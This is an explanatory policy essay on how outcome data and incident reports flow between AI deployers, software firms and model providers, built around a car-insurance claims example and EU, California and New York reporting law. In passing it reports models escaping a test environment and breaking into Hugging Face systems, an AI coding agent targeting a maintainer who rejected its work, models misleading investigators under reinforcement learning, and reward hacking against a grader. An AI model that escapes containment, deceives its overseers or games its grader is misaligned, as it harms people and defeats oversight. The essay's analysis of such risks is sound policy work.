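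Audits are simpler and more dependable. Suppose an insurer can save $50 by skipping the phone call and writing that the driver recovered. The auditor in the contract above checks 20 of 400 records, or 5%. If the auditor detects every false record it checks, cheating loses money once the penalty exceeds $50 / 0.05 = $1,000 per false record. If it detects only half of them, the penalty must exceed $2,000. Bank records make false reports of payments easy to catch. A driver's recovery is harder to verify because the auditor relies on the driver's memory some months later.

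### Paying per resolved case

Some companies that sell customer-service agents already have a financial reason to count outcomes. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help.

The insurer's support chat shows what can go wrong with the second part of that definition. There, the new version closed more chats than the old one (80% against 60%) but solved fewer problems. Suppose the software firm charges $1 for each resolved chat. For every 1,000 chats, it earns:

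| Definition of "resolved" | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The customer left without asking for a person | $600 | $800 |
| A later check found the problem solved | $540 | $600 |
| As above, minus $0.50 for each wrongly closed chat | $510 | $500 |

Under the loose definition, the firm earns $200 more from the new version, which is worse. The strict definition is fairer, but the firm still earns $60 more from the new version. The strict definition does not account for the customers whom the new version kept from reaching human staff, who would have solved half of their problems. The firm earns more from the old version only if each wrongly closed chat costs it more than about 43 cents on top of the lost fee.

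The seller usually drafts the definition of a resolution, though a large enough buyer can negotiate it. An insurer that pays per resolution has a reason to want a strict definition. But a loose one makes the insurer's own figures look good and reduces its staffing costs, and customers who gave up have no part in the negotiation. Random follow-up calls to customers would give both companies a figure that neither can improve by rewording the contract.

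The model provider may never see even a strict count of resolutions. The software firm earns money per resolution but pays the provider for usage, under terms such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The provider earns the same from a thousand tokens of useful advice as from a thousand tokens of wrong advice, and may earn more when an agent needs several attempts. The software firm learns which answers work. It can use that knowledge to improve its instructions or choose between competing models, and has little reason to give it away.

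A provider could take a share of the resolution fee instead of charging for usage. It would then need the resolution records to check what it was owed, and it would lose money when its model failed. This arrangement would give the provider outcome data, but it would also give it a financial interest in keeping the definition of "resolved" loose.

### Learning from records that stay with the insurer

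Many of the objections to sharing concern the file, which the provider doesn't need for some purposes. To tell world A from world B, where adjusters have stopped checking cars, the provider needs to know only how many of 100 random claims were settled correctly. The insurer can count them and send the total.

Totals can still reveal something about individuals. If an insurer reports 61 reopened claims out of 400 and later corrects this to 60 out of 399, anyone who knows whose claim it removed can tell that the claim had been reopened. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each total. At a common setting, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 claims. In a sample of 400 with a true rate of 20%, the count already varies by about 8 through chance, so the added noise hardly matters. Protecting small groups reduces accuracy more, because the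 same noise can obscure a count as small as three.

The US Food and Drug Administration built a more flexible system, called Sentinel, after Congress told it in 2007 to develop a way to monitor drug safety through existing health records. Health insurers and other partners keep their records on their own computers but convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to know, for example, whether a drug raises the risk of stroke, a coordinating centre sends the same program to the partners. Each partner runs it locally and returns mostly summary results, which the centre combines.

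An AI provider could, in the same way, ask car insurers what share of calls where the assistant wrote "no injuries" led to a medical bill within 180 days, and whether the assistant's new version did better. No conversation or medical record would have to leave an insurer. Fifty insurers together might also have enough cases to find harms that a single insurer would miss.

Most of the work is preparation. All the insurers would have to store the model version and use the same definition of a medical bill, so the contract still needs its first two clauses. Someone would also have to run the network. Insurers may prefer a university or trade body to the provider, because an independent operator could refuse questions designed to reveal one company's prices. A public agency backs Sentinel, but it isn't clear who would pay for the equivalent in car insurance.

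The provider can learn from queries that a version fails, but not always why. An engineer who learns that 12% of "no injuries" summaries were wrong will want to read some of them. As a compromise, the insurer could have adjusters write general comments on the failures, such as "the assistant never asked about pain", and remove personal details before sending the comments. In the experiments by Ye and Benton, written feedback of this kind was enough to train a useful reward model.

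*Federated training* lets the provider learn from individual cases without collecting them. The provider sends each insurer a copy of a model, and the insurer trains it on local files and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The provider averages the changes and repeats the process. A provider with a closed model is unlikely to send its weights to 50 insurers, but it could send a small reward model that learns to predict which summaries lead to reopened claims. It could then use the combined reward model to train the closed model on its own computers.

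The changes to the weights can leak details of the training files, so the insurers may need to combine these changes under encryption or add noise. Averaging can also obscure differences between insurers. If adjusters at three of 50 insurers have stopped inspecting cars, the averaged reward model may learn mostly from the other 47, unless it receives information about how each insurer works.

False reports are harder to catch when deployers keep their records in-house. A provider that receives only totals or weight changes can't tell whether an insurer left out its worst claims or marked unanswered calls as recoveries. This makes the contract's independent auditor even more useful, since the auditor can visit the insurer and check 20 files against its reports without giving the provider any records.

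## Incident reports from deployers

A feedback-sharing contract only covers deployers that choose to sign one. A reporting law can oblige the others to disclose harm they would rather keep quiet. But as of December 2026, existing laws mostly require reports to regulators. In the EU, California and New York, no rule requires an insurer to tell the company that trained its assistant's model about a bad settlement, unless that company also built the assistant. These laws also cover only events that meet their definition of an *incident*, and thousands of slightly low settlements may not.

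### Ten thousand small losses

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any event in which someone alleges that an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD counts events that directly or indirectly led to actual harm, including harm to health, property or communities and violations of human rights.

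The EU AI Act defines a narrower category, "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" there means one of four things:

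- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

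Suppose, as before, that the assistant's letters lead 10,000 drivers to accept $300 too little each, for a total loss of $3 million.

| Definition | Near misses | Gradual harm | The 10,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Included | Not excluded | Count once somebody alleges the harm |
| OECD | Excluded | A "series of events" can count | Probably count as harm to property |
| EU serious incident | Excluded | No rule for adding up small harms | Probably don't count |
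| California and New York | Excluded, except for some deception | No rule for adding up small harms | Don't count |

The broad definitions include the drivers but don't require anyone to report their cases. The database depends largely on news coverage and volunteers, and a driver who doesn't know that an offer was low won't allege anything. Even if one did, it is unclear whether the database should record one incident or 10,000, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

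Under the EU definition, a $300 loss is not serious harm to property, though a $3 million loss might be. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Act mentions harm spreading "at scale across the value chain" but provides no way to detect such patterns. The drivers could still qualify if the letters offered less to people from one ethnic group, since that might breach rules against discrimination, however small the amounts. Someone would have to compare thousands of settlements by group to find out.

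The insurer couldn't avoid the definition of a serious incident just because an adjuster signed the letters. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 includes indirect causes, such as an incorrect AI analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

The underpayments fall far below California's threshold, which Gomez and colleagues give as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. At $300 each, the assistant would have to underpay over 3.3 million drivers to reach $1 billion, and the damage would still have to come from "a single incident".

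DORA, the EU's rules on IT failures in finance, handles this better by requiring companies to combine related incidents that share a root cause. One of its thresholds is a financial impact of €100,000, which the drivers' combined loss would easily exceed. Gomez and colleagues tried a similar rule on ten AI incidents, including a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Each image alone fell below the severity threshold, but their framework escalated the case once it grouped the images.

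### From the insurer to the regulator

The EU's reporting duties apply mainly to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The insurance entry on the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an assistant that takes calls about car accidents probably isn't on it. A similar tool that priced health insurance would normally be. For a high-risk system, the route looks like this:

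| Who acts | What it must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the system provider | Throughout its use |
| Deployer that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Inform the system provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system | Without undue delay |
| Deployer that identifies a serious incident | Inform the system provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
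| System provider | Report the serious incident to the national authority | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a critical infrastructure failure or "widespread infringement" |
| System provider | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem | Without delay after reporting |
| National authority | Take appropriate measures | Within 7 days of the report |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, and its *Article 73* sets the deadlines. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms many people in several member states at once. A deployer that can't reach the system provider must report the incident itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft guidance would apply this rule after 24 hours without an answer.

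The system provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also tell the authorities before any investigation that changes the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. This rule matters for software that a company can update within hours.

The 15 days begin when the system provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an insurer might face the deadline only if it compares its October payments with the March summaries. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. An insurer that kept the March conversation for only six months could delete it in September, a month before the settlement. But the period must also suit the system's purpose, and claims that take seven months to settle are a good reason to keep logs longer. Insurers and other financial institutions must also follow the record-keeping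 rules of financial services law.

Under the same article, a financial institution counts as meeting its monitoring duty if it complies with existing rules on internal governance. The exception refers only to monitoring, so the duty to report serious incidents seems to remain. But the existing rules may not require an insurer to check whether its AI summaries were right.

Post-market monitoring could fill some of this gap. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the system provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring outcome signals. However, the data "may be provided by deployers", which is weaker than requiring every insurer to send its October files. The Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. If providers had to list the outcomes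 they track and the number of cases covered, the template could improve outcome data more than the incident rules do.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, delayed much of this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, deployers' duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act, which contains those duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX.

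Formally, then, system providers have had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is hard to see whom the reporting duty could apply to before December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports this reading, since it doesn't mention high-risk systems among the rules that authorities began enforcing in August 2026. The Act also set a deadline of August 2025 for guidance on Article 73, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted after the Omnibus passed that the Commission still hadn't published the final version.

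General EU product rules oblige even the provider of a system outside the high-risk list to inform authorities if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). A car insurer's low offers would probably not meet that test unless they discriminated.

### Does the report reach the model's maker?

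In Article 26, "the provider" that a deployer must inform is the provider of the high-risk system, usually the software firm. That firm then reports to a national authority, and neither step includes the company that trained the model.

The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the software firm and the model's maker to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker will give the firm so that it can comply with the Act. Makers of open-weight models have this duty too, because the exemption for free and open-source components excludes general-purpose models. The article doesn't require the software firm to send anything back to the maker.

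Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion about investigations. Article 73 requires the system provider to cooperate with the authorities but creates no equivalent duty between companies in the supply chain, so a model's maker owes the provider only the help set out in their agreement under Article 25. Schnurr recommends that these agreements let system providers request information when they suspect a serious incident, and that suppliers share incidents from other products that use the same model. A request would at least alert the maker to a possible problem, but the software firm has no need to make one if it thinks its own instructions caused the error.

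The maker also has its own reporting duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. This duty is already in force, but a maker can't report a settlement it doesn't know about, and Article 55 doesn't require deployers to tell the maker about it.

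According to Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to watching news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to giving downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report incidents. They must report an incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

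So the model's maker has to provide a way to report incidents, but the insurer doesn't have to use it. News articles are a poor substitute for the insurer's reports, because an article about a low settlement is unlikely to name the model behind the insurer's assistant, let alone its version.

Regulators could pass the information on to the model's maker. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. If three countries each reported an incident involving an insurance product built on the same model, and the reports named the model, an official could notice the pattern and contact the maker. Article 73 does not require the official to do this.

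When the same company or group makes both the model and the system, the maker is the "provider" that the deployer must inform of incidents. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising such systems. But under the EU rules, an insurer that builds its own assistant on another company's model, as Travelers did, could report an incident to the authority without telling any other company.

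### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a small group of companies, the frontier developers, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (Sidhu and colleagues). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

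The RAISE Act likewise covers developers of frontier models and creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. An earlier version of the bill defined safety incidents by their potential for critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition.

Neither law requires a company to report incidents just because it uses a frontier model. An insurer that discovered its assistant had underpaid every injured driver for a year might not have to report it under either law. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York should extend reporting across the whole deployment supply chain, partly because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents themselves. It also argues that a model's autonomy, its tools and the setting where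 people use it are better measures of risk than the computing power used to train it.

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Where these jurisdictions have binding duties, the duties mostly fall on deployers, online platforms and companies that a regulator already supervises. The authorities there may learn about the harm but have little power over whoever trained the model.

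A case in July 2026 showed how high the American threshold is. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An insurance settlement would surely not meet it either. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the EU rules covered this incident but might not cover similar ones in future.

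### One company sees the cause, another the harm

Better definitions can't solve the problem that Gomez and colleagues call *detection asymmetry*. In most types of AI incident, the developer is almost the only one that can see the early danger, and the people who could assess the harm can't see what triggered it. For example, a developer may notice that a model has helped someone with a biological weapon but be unable to see whether an attack follows. Gomez and colleagues add that developers have the least institutional incentive to report.

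Suppose the provider updates its model on March 1, and whenever a caller doesn't mention pain, the new version writes "no injuries" instead of "none reported so far". The provider knows about the change but sees no harm in it. By autumn, the insurer is reopening more injury claims than usual, which could hurt its results for the year, but it may not know that the model changed. If the two combined their records, they would see that the rise began with calls taken on March 1.

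A rule that punishes concealment wouldn't help in this example, because neither company is hiding anything. Both companies would have to report information that doesn't yet amount to an incident, such as dated model changes from the provider and monthly rates of reopened claims from the insurer, and someone would have to compare the two sets of data.

Gomez and colleagues want a few extreme dangers reported before anyone confirms harm. They set three conditions: little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm, and no single party that can see both the danger and the result. A similar rule already requires countries to notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox. Low settlements meet only the third condition, so reporting every doubtful letter immediately would be excessive.

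### Two hundred harms and five reports

Even a clear duty to report produces few reports if people miss most of the harm. Suppose an assistant harms 200 people a month. People notice half of these harms, someone traces a fifth of the noticed ones to the model, and companies report a quarter of those:

200 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 5 reports

A regulator that receives 10 reports the next month might mistakenly conclude that the model has become more dangerous. If each harm independently has the same small chance of leading to a report, about 3% of months will have 10 or more reports by chance. Over a year, there is roughly a one in three chance of at least one such month.

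The increase could also be real without reflecting more harm. If the insurer trains its staff and they report half of the traced cases instead of a quarter, the average rises to 10 while the number of harms stays at 200. More worryingly, harms could double to 400 while staff report only an eighth of the traced cases, and the regulator would still receive five reports on average.

Multiplying the reports by 40 gives the right total only if the assumed shares of harms noticed, traced and reported are all correct, and in practice nobody knows them. If people notice 40–60% of harms, trace 10–30% of the harms they notice and report 15–35% of the harms they trace, five reports could mean from about 80 harms to more than 800. Rare harms may not appear in the reports. Even if one harm in 40 is reported on average, a harm that happens once a month has a 74% chance of producing no report in a year.

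The example assumes that 97.5% of harms go unreported, which is not far from the rate for drug side effects. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting, and the median study found that 94% went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. I don't expect AI reporting to do better at first, because doctors know which drug a patient took and have had official reporting schemes for decades, while an adjuster may not even know which model wrote a summary.

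Even with automated monitoring, people still need to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only known incidents in running cloud services, where operators are looking for faults. Software is probably much worse at detecting a low settlement, because nothing in the system breaks.

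The public databases are hard to interpret in the same way. Schwab and colleagues cite a 55% rise in the AI Incident Database, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. More harm could explain this, but so could more users, more journalists covering AI or more volunteers submitting cases. If companies also reported how many cases their systems had handled, a regulator could at least separate growth in use from growth in the rate of reported harm.

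Random audits work better than incident reports for common, small harms. Suppose the insurer normally underpays 5% of claims and checks 400 random claims each month. If it investigates whenever it finds 29 or more underpayments, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, the same as with a threshold of 10 reports. If the true rate rose to 8%, the audit would catch the increase in about 74% of months. The average number of reports would rise from five to eight a month, so the regulator would see 10 or more in only 28% of months.

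Gomez and colleagues recommend tolerance-based monitoring for harms that continue at a low level without a clear start or end. Financial companies already do this with fraud, tracking losses and acting when they exceed a set limit. For AI, companies would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously before setting limits. Regulators should still investigate a death without waiting for a trend.

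### Which reforms would help

The numbers in the example also show where a reform would make the most difference:

| Change | Reports from 200 harms |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 |
| People notice every harm | 10 |
| Companies report every harm they trace to the model | 20 |
| Someone traces every noticed harm to its cause | 25 |

*Mandatory reporting* mainly affects the third row. Even with perfect compliance, 180 of the 200 harms would go unreported, because companies can't report harms that nobody noticed or traced. A duty that begins when a company learns of a problem can also discourage it from looking for problems. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

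There is still a good case for making reports mandatory. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had broken into. A driver whose insurance claim was underpaid has no security team to discover the error. For deployers, a duty to report regularly might work better than a duty to report only the incidents they know about. Each large insurer could report every quarter how many AI-assisted claims it handled, how many it checked, even if it checked none, and how many were wrong.

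*Near-miss channels* could provide more data, sooner. Aviation authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle, and GovAI wants mandatory AI reporting to include them. In claims work, an adjuster who corrects a mistaken "no injuries" in a summary before anyone relies on it has caught a near miss. If adjusters correct 5% of 20,000 summaries a year, the insurer will have 1,000 examples, most available the day after the call. But the count would also fall if adjusters became too busy to check, and a regulator might mistake that for an improvement. The insurer would have to recheck a random sample of approved summaries to tell the difference.

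Reporters may also need protection, because the drivers' lawyers could use a report as evidence. According to act legal, the Commission already says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. Lawmakers could bar the report itself as evidence but still let the drivers obtain the underlying claim files. If the protection covered the files too, an insurer could report its mistakes and keep the $3 million. A safe harbour for companies also wouldn't protect an adjuster who notices the pattern and fears being fired for mentioning it.

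*Independent investigation* would address detection asymmetry most directly. An investigator with legal powers could get the provider's record of model changes and the insurer's claim files, and compare them. GovAI recommends such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on which data developers must preserve. It found that the limited, voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. The EU rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

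Investigating every low settlement is too expensive, so regulators would need a way to choose cases, such as an audit result above a set limit. They would also need to know which system was involved. In one of the incidents in Gomez and colleagues' test, an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody had identified its operator or the model behind it. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents. An insurer could get much of the same benefit by storing the model version with each call.

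*AI agents could also file reports themselves.* The claims assistant could report a failed payment immediately, but not a neck injury that appears after the call. A separate agent at the insurer could read closed files, compare them with the March summaries and draft a report whenever the two conflicted. Noticing and tracing problems would then take much less work. But Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods to limit this. The files should therefore be checked by a different agent from the one that wrote the summaries, preferably one that runs on a different model.

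False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose 20 of an insurer's 20,000 yearly claims involve a serious harm. An agent that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will draft about 216 reports, 16 of them correct. An employee who spent ten minutes on each could check them all in 36 hours, which is worth the time to find 16 serious harms. If 50 insurers let their agents send the drafts straight to a regulator, the regulator would receive 10,800 reports a year, about 10,000 of them wrong.

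## Correcting a model after release

Correcting the fault behind a confirmed report of harm takes four steps: detecting that something is wrong, finding the cause, making a change, and checking that results improved. OpenAI noticed and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because people could see the flattery in the text. A fault that shows only in the October file takes much longer to correct, and usually no single company can carry out every step.

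| Step | In the claims example | Does it need outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | The insurer reopens more injury claims than last year | Yes, unless the fault is visible in the text |
| Find the cause | The software firm reruns old calls with one part changed | Only to show that the difference in the text matters |
| Change something | The firm tells the assistant to write "none reported so far" | No, unless the change is training on outcomes |
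| Check the result | The insurer compares how many claims it reopens | Yes |

Making a change is often easier than finding out whether it worked. The software firm can add a line to the assistant's instructions in an afternoon, but without the claim files, it won't know whether the line prevented any bad settlements or only made the summaries longer.

### Five places to look for one fault

Suppose again that the provider updates its model on March 1, and that by autumn the insurer is reopening more injury claims than usual. The update is an obvious possible cause, but the fault could be in at least five places.

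| Possible fault | How to test for it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the new version writes "no injuries" whenever a caller doesn't mention pain | Run saved calls through the old and new versions | Provider |
| Prompt: an instruction to keep summaries short makes the model drop caveats | Remove the instruction and run the calls again | Software firm |
| Retrieved documents: the assistant reads last year's policy pages | Run the calls with the current pages | Software firm or insurer |
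| Staff procedure: adjusters approve summaries without phoning the driver | Have another adjuster recheck a random sample | Insurer |
| Claims rules: the insurer closes a claim if no medical bill arrives within 30 days | Count the reopened claims that a longer wait would have caught | Insurer |

Replaying saved calls can reveal a fault in the model, the prompt or the documents. The software firm replays 200 calls from March with one of these changed and compares the new summaries with the old ones. This works for summaries because the transcript is fixed, but it works less well for the conversation itself because nobody knows how the caller would have answered a different question.

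Changing one part at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when two parts change together. Suppose the old model with the old instructions gets 4 of the 200 summaries wrong. The new model alone raises this to 6 and the new instructions alone raise it to 8, but together they produce 40 wrong summaries. The firm would find this only by running all four combinations, or eight if the documents had changed too.

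Replay works only while the old model is still running. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, or less if safety requires it. If OpenAI announced in mid-March that it was retiring the insurer's model, it could switch the model off in mid-September, before the October settlement showed that anything was wrong. The insurer could prepare by running a fixed set of calls through the old model before the shutdown and saving the answers.

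### Three changes to Claude Code

Even a company that controls both the model and the product can struggle to find the cause of a problem. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began complaining that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Result |
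|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The tool became forgetful and repeated itself |
| A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | April 16 to April 20 | Coding scores fell by 3% on one test |

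Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, and its tests were too narrow to catch the 3% drop. Anthropic found that drop by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running broader tests. It noted that the damage came from the new line in combination with other changes to the prompt.

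Users with their own records could help developers find faults in a released model. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and reported that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't verify everything in her audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported. Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the faults.

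Programmers notice quickly when a tool forgets what it was doing. A similar fault in an insurer's claims assistant could last until the insurer compared its files, because the other driver in a car accident never sees the assistant's summary and so can't complain that its wording has changed.

### Comparing versions in a staged release

After these faults, Anthropic promised to introduce risky changes gradually. In a *staged release*, the provider sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Software assigns requests to versions at random, but all requests about one claim should go to the same version so that the settlement can be attributed to it. Once the claims settle, each insurer reports a success rate for each version and the number of claims it is based on, so the insurer doesn't have to share any claim files.

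Random assignment also means that a change in staff procedure can't by itself explain a gap between the versions, because the same adjusters apply the same rules to both groups of claims.

The number of claims needed depends on how large a fall the provider wants to detect. With 5% significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the number per version is roughly

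n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 claims per version, while detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes only about 200. A staged release can therefore catch a serious failure early, but it takes longer to catch a small one. Small failures can still matter, since a fall of two percentage points over a million claims adds 20,000 wrong settlements.

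Under the feedback-sharing contract described earlier, 50 insurers would supply about 10,000 records a year for each version. Collecting 3,800 would take four to five months, and the last of those claims might take another seven months to settle. By then the provider may be close to retiring both versions. For example, OpenAI plans to remove its August 2025 GPT-5 model from the API on December 11, 2026, 16 months after release.

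The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from one insurer tend to resemble each other. Suppose each of the 50 insurers insists on using a single version, so that 25 use each. The provider then has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of claims per insurer and ρ measures how similar they are. Even if ρ is only 0.01, 25 insurers can never supply more information than 2,500 independent claims, however many files they send. The provider couldn't reliably detect the two-point fall at all.

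Randomly assigning each insurer's claims to the old or new version avoids most of this problem because the versions are compared within the same insurer. But the new version may work better for some insurers than others. If its effect varies between insurers with a standard deviation of 3 points, the provider needs about 5,900 claims per version to draw a conclusion about insurers in general.

Gradually raising the new version's share of claims can also distort the comparison. Suppose both versions settle 92% of June claims correctly but only 84% of July claims, after a hailstorm. The new version handles 1,000 of 10,000 claims in June and 5,000 of 10,000 in July. Over the two months, its success rate is 85% and the old version's is 89%, although they did equally well in each month. Insurers should therefore report each month's results separately.

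### Silent updates

A comparison like this requires everyone to know which version handled which claim. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether companies publish enough information for that. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure linking it to a named version and date. The change might be to the model's weights, a safety filter, hidden instructions or the software that selects which model answers.

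Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers and seven hosting services, using public documents and ordinary access to their APIs.

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which fixed version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
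| Lets outsiders verify that it is serving the model in its safety report | 0 of 9 |

Scores averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Most providers announced new models and prices reliably, but fewer than half documented changes in how an existing version behaved. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Customers could follow those changes in the release notes but not from the name.

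The scores measure disclosure, not how often providers make hidden changes, so a provider could score badly without ever changing a released model. One author did all the scoring, although the other checked the evidence afterwards.

Still, missing labels make outcome records much harder to interpret. Suppose the insurer's success rate falls from 90% to 80% for calls after March 16, when the provider switches a general model name to a newer model. March as a whole averages about 85%. If the insurer also changed its adjusters' procedure that month, either change could explain the monthly figures. Sorting claims by settlement date makes this worse, because for months each batch will mix calls from before and after the switch, making a sudden drop look like a slow decline. With a version and a date on every call, the insurer could compare claims from calls before and after March 16.

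An insurer can partly protect itself by requesting a fixed version, storing the version name returned with each answer, and repeating the same test calls every week. But the insurer has to trust that the name is accurate. The hosting service Replicate offers stronger protection by identifying each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, which lets a customer confirm that the files are identical to those it tested.

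Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log any change to a component such as a filter or the hidden instructions. Larger changes in behaviour would require new documentation or a full re-evaluation. A dated log would probably be the most useful of these to an insurer, who could use it to identify which days to compare even if nobody yet knew that a change had done harm.

### Training with the insurer's own grader

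A deployer can also correct a model, using outcomes that the provider never sees. One method, described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, is to fine-tune the model on a score that the deployer defines. The deployer uploads prompts and a *grader*, a program or model that scores answers. OpenAI's system generates several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

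An insurer could build a grader from closed claims. The model would read a saved call and estimate the probability, p, that an injury will appear later. The file shows whether one did (y = 1) or didn't (y = 0), and the grader awards

1 − (p − y)²

If one in ten such drivers turns out to be hurt, an estimate of 10% earns 0.91 on average. "No injuries" amounts to an estimate of zero, which earns 0.90, so the correct estimate scores slightly higher.

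This also avoids a limitation of real outcomes, which can normally be used to score only the answer that the caller received. Whether the driver was hurt doesn't depend on the wording of the summary, so one closed file can be used to score any number of new answers. The final payment can't be used this way, because the summary may have influenced it.

OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, which even a small insurer could supply. It also warns about reward hacking. Testing the trained model on newer claims would help catch that, though a flaw in the grader would affect those scores too.

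However, OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop all new training jobs on January 6, 2027. The only model it supported, o4-mini, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with its fine-tuned versions. An insurer that had spent a year correcting such a model would have to repeat the training on another one.

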